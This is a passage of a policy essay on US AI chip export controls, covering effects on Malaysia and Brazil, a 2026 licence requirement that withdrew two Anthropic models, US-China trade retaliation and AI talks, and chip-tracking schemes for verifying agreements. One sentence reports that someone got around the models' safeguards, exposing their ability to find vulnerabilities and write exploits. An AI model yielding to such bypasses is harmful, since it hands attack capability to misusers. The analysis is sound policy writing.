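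Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies, but would not let them stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He said American companies may export chips made in Malaysia only to the United States, whereas the November rule covers chips going into Malaysian data centres. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) presents his remarks as a response to that rule, but he may have been describing wider trade talks. He did not expect the condition to cause trouble, because "we have no other choice" if Malaysia wants to advance its chip and electronics industries.

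Brazil had more reason to be surprised. President Lula's government at first said little except that it was assessing the impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). BIS cites a higher-than-normal risk of diversion but, according to Queiroz's *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* (2026), names no Brazilian company or case of diversion in Brazil. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) describes a data centre under construction at the port of Pecém, in Ceará state, as the most likely reason. Souza's *Data center no Brasil* also points to the Ceará project, which is for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

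If that is the reason, the country-wide licence is broader than it needs to be, because the other half of the November rule already covers data centres that provide large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. The licence also applies to buyers with no Chinese customers. Brazil's science ministry plans to spend about 1 billion reais on a public supercomputer for AI, which may need thousands of advanced chips. Queiroz notes that the rule covers public and private buyers alike, so a project meant to reduce Brazil's dependence on foreign computing may need American permission.

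### What the American exclusion means for local firms

Suppose a Brazilian company and an American one each want to put 5,000 AI chips in São Paulo for Brazilian customers. The American company can go ahead if someone files monthly reports on the shipments. The Brazilian company has to apply for a licence, and while it waits it may have trouble borrowing money, since few banks want to finance a building whose chips might never arrive. Brazil's Redata programme offers incentives to build data centres, but they can't make up for the US government refusing a licence.

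Even if American companies are easier to punish, BIS could offer the same exemption to a Brazilian company that filed the reports and agreed to inspections.

American companies may not fill the gap either. In November President Trump announced a plan to restrict them from building data centres abroad, to keep AI infrastructure in the United States. The details are not final. Kenanga Research, a Malaysian firm cited by Xinhua, estimates that American companies could move about 36 per cent of their overseas capacity home, which would affect about 10 per cent of Malaysia's planned capacity. They may still build some data centres abroad, because users often need one nearby, some countries require data to be stored locally, and the United States is short of power. If the plan goes ahead, though, Malaysian companies will need an American licence to build in Malaysia, and American companies will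 have a reason not to build there.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

US controls can also cut off a country's access to AI models without restricting its chips. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without a public rule. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before it could provide its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Officials reportedly acted because someone had found a way around the models' safeguards, exposing the models' ability to find unknown software vulnerabilities and write attacks that use them.

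Anthropic had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. Companies that had built them into their daily work had to stop mid-task, usually with no right to compensation.

Access returned in stages. A second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, which otherwise went only to approved American institutions. International users got Fable back on 1 July, after 19 days without it, with tighter safeguards.

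Legal commentators thought this was the first time the United States had enforced export controls against the use of a running model, rather than against shipping chips or transferring a model's parameters. The government had published no criteria for the decision and at first made no exception for allies. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. BIS has since removed the Diffusion Rule's controls on model parameters, but the June letters relied on broader export control law, so BIS could presumably send another.

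The case is strong evidence that foreign users depend on American decisions, but weaker evidence of discrimination against poor countries, since French and American users lost the models on the same day as everyone else. It also shows that owning chips does not guarantee access to a model. A hospital in Jakarta with its own H100s would still have lost access to Fable, because Anthropic does not publish the model's parameters.

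### American deals, Huawei and open-weight models

Washington also encourages exports. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. If a GB300 equals about 2.5 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic, each company can buy roughly 88,000 H100-equivalents, more than the 50,000 that the Diffusion Rule would have allocated to an entire country. India is not among the five countries to which exports now need licences, and Microsoft announced in December 2025 that it would invest $17.5 billion there over four years.

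These deals are evidence against the idea that the United States simply wants to keep AI from everyone else, but they depend on American approval or American owners. So does the Commerce Department's programme for exporting full packages of AI technology, which could leave a buyer dependent on American suppliers for chips, cloud services and models. Brookings (2026) describes choke points at every layer of AI, from minerals to talent, and recommends "managed interdependence". In practice, a government would list what it depends on at each layer, find second suppliers where it can, and insist on technical standards that let it switch suppliers.

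Huawei is the obvious alternative supplier of chips. It has looked at markets including Malaysia and Egypt, and leads a campaign backed by the Chinese government to export Chinese AI technology, according to The Straits Times. But it can't make enough chips for its customers at home. Epoch AI expects it to make the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026. If it exported a tenth of that, all its foreign customers would share 88,000, about as much as Washington approved for G42 alone. Buyers would also have to weigh BIS's warning that using some of Huawei's Ascend chips may break American law.

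Chinese open-weight models spread more easily than Chinese chips, and a downloaded copy would have been a useful backup in June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend these models as a hedge, but warn that Beijing could restrict later versions, for instance if attackers used Chinese models against Chinese interests.

They also need hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits, or half a byte, for each parameter:

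2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1,400 gigabytes

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of the model needs at least 18 of them, and more to hold users' conversations in memory. Many governments could afford that. A Malaysian or Brazilian buyer would now probably need a licence even for 18 chips, though it could use a smaller model, weaker chips or an American cloud company instead.

### How well the colonial charge fits

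The critics' claim about unequal status fits this record best, mainly because of the tiers and the exemption for American-owned companies. Weakness alone does not explain the list of five countries, however. Singapore is richer per person than the United States, and some of the companies that BIS accuses of diversion are in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Brazil has a stronger complaint because BIS has not accused any Brazilian company of wrongdoing, so its government can hardly know what it would have to fix to get off the list.

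The claim about dependence is also well supported, but "colonial" describes the problem poorly because rich allies share it. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, because the United States could deny access to GPS in a crisis. Few countries could afford to do the same for frontier AI. But officials cut off Anthropic's models over a security flaw and restored access within three weeks, which is quite different from cutting them off to apply pressure in a tariff dispute. Anwar's talks come closer to what critics fear, since he raised the chip restrictions with both President Trump and the US trade representative.

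There is much less evidence that the controls have blocked development. For most countries without AI chips, American licensing was not the obstacle. In Malaysia the rule threatens real investment, but much of that was in computing power for Chinese companies, and losing it would not necessarily stop Malaysians from using AI. Critics need cases in which a local buyer wanted chips for local users, had the money and electricity, and could not get a licence. Brazil's supercomputer could become such a case. If BIS approves the chips quickly, the licence requirement will have caused offence but little practical harm. A refusal, or a delay of a year or two, would hold back a public project with no known Chinese customer.

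## What the controls do to international cooperation

Some dangers of AI, such as terrorists using it for cyberattacks, would be easier to handle if the United States and China worked together. Critics of the chip controls think the controls make cooperation less likely, because a government that believes its rival is trying to hold it back has little reason to share information or accept limits. Supporters think the controls give Washington something to bargain with, and that nobody could enforce a limit on AI without knowing where the chips are.

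Both sides can find support in a simple model of a race to build a powerful AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, describes teams that each have a capability c and choose a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and the chance that its AI causes a disaster is 1 − s. If the leader's capability is 0.6 ahead of a rival that takes no precautions, it can choose a safety level of almost 0.6 and still win, with about a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If it is only 0.1 ahead, the chance is about 90 per cent.

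Amodei's hope that American companies could use part of their lead to work on safety depends on this effect. But the model also includes enmity, which is how much each team would mind losing to the other, and teams with more enmity take fewer precautions. Chip controls probably increase both the lead and the enmity, and nobody has good estimates of either.

President Trump's remarks count against Amodei's hope. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when Trump agreed to an AI alert system with Xi Jinping in September, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

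### Minerals in exchange for chips

China refines nearly all the world's gallium and much of its germanium, which manufacturers use in chips, fibre optics and military sensors. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published limits on chip-making machines, China announced that exporters of both metals would need licences. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS released its rule on memory and chip-making tools, China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025 it required export licences for seven rare earths, this time in response to Trump's tariffs, and some foreign car factories soon ran short of rare-earth magnets.

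The worst escalation followed the US affiliates rule of September 2025. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), the rule extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed firms. BIS added the stakes together, so the rule would cover a company owned 30 per cent by one listed firm and 25 per cent by another.

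On 9 October China answered with a similar claim over foreign goods. Companies abroad would need its permission to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff. He and Xi met in South Korea at the end of the month, and both governments then suspended their new measures for a year. BIS expected the suspension of its rule to avoid 245 licence applications. That is surprisingly few for a rule that caused such a dispute, though many sellers would probably have dropped the affected customers without applying.

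The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension, which was due to lapse on 9 November 2026, to 10 January 2027. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China also extended its suspension of controls on 16 American organisations on its own control list by two months.

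A week later BIS filed the remote access rule. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed, according to the Global Times. But on 24 November the ministry extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January (Xinhua, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). Its ban on sales to American military users stayed in force throughout (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026).

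The controls gave Washington leverage, but China had leverage too, and both governments used theirs mainly on trade. The United States temporarily suspended the affiliates rule in exchange for access to minerals. China made no public promise about AI safety, even after the United States licensed sales of the H200, its largest concession on chips.

### Whether tighter controls stopped the AI talks

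The timing of talks on AI does not fit well with the claim that the controls prevent cooperation. If the claim were true, talks should stall when Washington tightens the controls and resume when it relaxes them.

| Period | US chip controls | US-Chinese cooperation on AI |
|---|---|---|
| October to November 2023 | Tightened | China signs the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks two weeks later |
| May 2024 | No major new rule | First official talks, in Geneva |
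| November to December 2024 | Tightened in December | In November, Biden and Xi agree that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons |
| 2025 | Tightened until April, partly relaxed from July | No official talks |
| January to May 2026 | H200 rule relaxed | Trump and Xi agree in May to start a dialogue |
| September 2026 | No major new rule | Dialogue and incident channel announced |
| November 2026 | Tightened | Leaders meet in Shenzhen and promise more cooperation |

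During the longest gap in official talks, from May 2024 to September 2026, the United States both tightened the controls and made its biggest relaxation of them since 2022. A new American administration and a tariff war are at least as likely as the controls to have caused the gap. There are also only a handful of events to compare, and a meeting can take place without achieving anything. At Geneva the Chinese side spent part of its time complaining about American restrictions, which is some evidence that the controls hinder talks even when they go ahead.

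The May 2026 summit in Beijing produced little. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, counted few major new deals of any kind. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the leaders discussed guardrails for AI but signed nothing.

At the September summit in Washington, the US and China went further and announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, which some compared to the Cold War "red telephone". But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

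In October the US government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese companies' AI, and China objected strongly (China Economic Net's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026)). The dialogue continued despite this too. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Six days later BIS filed the remote access rule, which the Treasury had helped to write.

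The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi held their talks in Shenzhen. Xi still gave Trump a rare welcome at the airport, and the Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told the same outlet that officials in Beijing blamed the rule on divisions within the administration and saw Trump as their best hope of stopping further controls. If she is right, tighter controls may have made China more eager to talk, at least to Trump. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the chip dispute remained unresolved.

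After returning from China, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). His account is one side's summary, so it is weak evidence of what each government thinks it promised.

The critics' strongest argument therefore concerns the quality of the talks. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that technical cooperation needs a minimum of confidence and asks both governments to avoid new restrictions just before a dialogue. She would start with the misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists, where the two governments' interests are closest. She also criticises Beijing for never publishing a clear agenda of its own.

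Even if Washington dropped every chip control, the talks would still face another obstacle. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that they need agencies on both sides that can test models, define thresholds and follow up on decisions, and that without these agencies the leaders' support "produces a channel rather than a process".

### What the Netherlands and Japan gave up

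The controls also depend on cooperation among allies. The October 2022 rule stopped American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research from selling many advanced chip-making tools to China, but ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan could still sell theirs. The American companies complained that they were losing customers to foreign rivals, and Washington pressed the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt similar restrictions.

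The United States, Japan and the Netherlands agreed in January 2023 to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment to China, but never published the agreement. That July, Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment. The Netherlands did the same in September for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines, which are a generation older than the extreme ultraviolet machines it had already kept from China. Neither government named China in its rules. When the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied its controls to more foreign-made tools in December 2024, it exempted both countries because they had controls of their own. Japan and the Netherlands had given up some sales and some freedom over trade policy, but they kept the right to license their own companies' exports.

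China provided about 14 per cent of ASML's revenue in 2022 and about 36 per cent in 2024, as Chinese factories hurried to buy the machines they could still get. ASML's accounts show no immediate loss from the controls, but its sales to China will probably fall once those factories have enough older machines or can buy Chinese ones.

The harm to the Netherlands was more visible in the case of Nexperia, a maker of simple chips for cars. Nexperia is based in the Netherlands but belonged to Wingtech, a Chinese company on the Entity List, so the affiliates rule would have covered it. The Dutch government took control of important company decisions on 30 September 2025, citing poor management and denying that it had acted under American pressure. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers in several countries ran short of parts. The Dutch government suspended its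 order in November.

The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2026, would give allied governments a deadline to match American restrictions on chip-making tools. If they missed it, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies through the foreign direct product rule. This would close gaps in the controls, but it would also take away most of what the Netherlands and Japan kept in 2023. Other governments might then see less reason to agree to the next American request.

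### China's own proposals

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, the day after BIS released its tighter chip rules. The initiative calls for AI to stay under human control and for every country to have an equal right to develop it. It also opposes "exclusive groups" and the use of "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt supply chains, which plainly refers to the chip controls.

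In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation based in Shanghai, and China launched it a year later. Li made his proposal about five months before the United States launched Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains. The organisation can therefore hardly have begun as a reply to Pax Silica, though Xiao reports that some people in Washington see it as one. The two groups could still easily become rivals. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, at the Shanghai conference in July 2026.

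The United States and China have sometimes supported each other at the United Nations. The General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI in March 2024 and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity that July. Both passed without a vote, less than a year after the United States significantly tightened its chip rules.

American policy has since changed. In September 2025 a White House official told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. In February 2026 the United States was one of two countries to vote against appointing the members of a new UN scientific panel on AI, while 117 voted in favour. China can fairly say that it is now more willing than the United States to use the UN. But its proposals are mostly principles and offers of help, with no way to check whether China keeps its own promises.

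### Joint research

American and Chinese scientists might keep working together even when their governments stop cooperating. Stanford's AI Index for 2023 found that the number of joint American and Chinese AI papers had roughly quadrupled since 2010 but grew by only 2.1 per cent in 2021. The slowdown began before the chip controls, so the pandemic, visa restrictions and the China Initiative, under which the US Justice Department investigated scientists with Chinese ties, are more likely causes.

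Joint research has continued since. Wired found that about 3 per cent of papers at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, had authors from both American and Chinese institutions in 2024 and again in 2025. Papers are an incomplete measure of cooperation, however, because researchers can publish together without discussing how to test a dangerous model. Xiao reports that opportunities for direct contact are increasingly limited, and says researchers need to know that taking part in a meeting will not make later travel harder.

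Putting a company on the Entity List probably damages joint research more than the chip rules do, since in Cao and colleagues' study the listed companies that patented less were those with American partners. The US and Chinese governments also renewed their scientific cooperation agreement in December 2024, within days of a new chip rule, but limited it to basic research.

Meetings between former officials and other experts have continued. A China-US dialogue between government representatives and people outside government met in Beijing in August 2026 for the third time and discussed AI, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

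### How chip tracking could verify an agreement

Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without the other's consent. Each would want to know whether the other was cheating. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how inspectors might find out. The process has roughly four steps:

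1. Record every new AI chip at the factory, and have each country declare the chips it already owns.
2. Make sure the chips stay where their owners say they are.
3. Exclude data centres that could not contribute to a large training run.
4. Check what the remaining data centres are doing.

Inspectors could begin the second step immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. A later method would check a chip's location by timing its replies. A trusted server would send the chip a message, and the chip would sign it with a secret key and send it back. Signals travel at most about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip from a server in Singapore takes no more than 4 milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 kilometres. That rules out Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres away. But someone who extracted the key could use a computer in Singapore to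 sign replies for a chip in Shanghai.

In the fourth step, inspectors account for a data centre's computing time, a little like auditors checking a company's accounts. If an H100 does 400 trillion useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. A data centre with 50,000 H100s has 108 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors can confirm that it used 80 million of them for permitted work, the remaining 28 million are too few for a secret run of that size. But three such data centres would have 84 million unexplained chip-hours between them, enough for the run if they could train one model together. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors may have to watch even fairly small sites.

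Inspectors could confirm what the chips did by repeating a sample of the work in a data centre that both countries trust. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal links and a slow link to everything else. The slow link would be good enough for sending answers to users but too slow for training a large model across many groups.

Most of this technology is not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to hide the training. The H100 already counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, so a government could probably tamper with them.

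### Why export controls do not supply this

An export licence shows BIS who is supposed to receive a chip, but not where the chip is a year later or whose model it is training. Sellers must now investigate who will rent the chips they ship, but Malaysia's trade minister still had to ask Washington in December 2026 which companies were importing the chips.

Even simple inspections would help. When Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed's equipment, about 37 per cent of the GPUs the company had imported were missing. If inspectors had picked ten serial numbers at random and asked to see the chips, the chance that at least one was missing would have been

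1 − 0.63¹⁰ ≈ 99 per cent

A thief who removed only 1 in 100 chips would be much harder to catch, since even 60 checks would find a missing chip less than half the time.

The controls make verification easier in one way. Scher and Thiergart point out that if most AI chips are in a few countries, fewer governments have to agree to inspections. But the controls also give people a reason to hide chips. Zakaria estimates for ChinaTalk that half the compute inside China at the end of 2025 came from Chinese chips and a quarter from diverted foreign ones. American sales records would not include the Chinese chips, and owners who declared the diverted ones would be admitting to a breach of US law.

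One-sided tracking can also damage trust in the technology. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed that exported chips should report their location, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip had a "back door". Nvidia denied it. Chinese officials would now have more reason to suspect the very similar circuits that a treaty might need.

### Belfield's chip agreement and China's reasons to refuse

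Haydn Belfield proposes turning the controls into a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international AI agency would certify how each country regulates its most advanced AI, and only countries that passed could import the best chips. The agency would also promote research and share the benefits of AI. Governments would therefore get something in return for accepting inspections, which they do not under the present controls.

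Belfield wants to build the agreement in stages. It would start with a unique identifier for each chip and an international register, then add records of every change of owner and random audits. Security features on the chips would come next, and finally the agreement would support the agency's other inspections. He thinks this could take years or decades. He also thinks inspectors would have few developers to watch, since only five to ten companies can afford the largest training runs.

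China could object that the agreement would make permanent a system built to contain it. The chips would still come mainly from the United States and its allies, which could stop supplying them. Chinese officials limited purchases of the H200 even when the United States allowed its sale. Belfield's related plan for a US-led joint AI project leaves "agreements with adversaries" to its last phase, so a government that joined then would have had little say in the rules.

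The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a discouraging precedent. China denounced it for years as a way for the superpowers to protect their monopoly, and joined only in 1992, long after it had built its own weapons and with the privileges of a recognised nuclear state. If China treated chips the same way, it would join an agreement only once it no longer needed foreign chips, and access to them would then be a weak incentive.

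China might join sooner if it helped write the agreement and if the same inspections covered both American data centres and Huawei's chips. The United States would then have to open its companies to Chinese inspectors, which Congress would probably resist at least as strongly as Beijing resists the controls.

There may not be much time to settle this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that secure tracking features would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. If work began in January 2027, the features would be in general use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Until then, an agreement would have to rely mostly on inspectors counting chips in data centres, and neither government has publicly offered to let the other do that.
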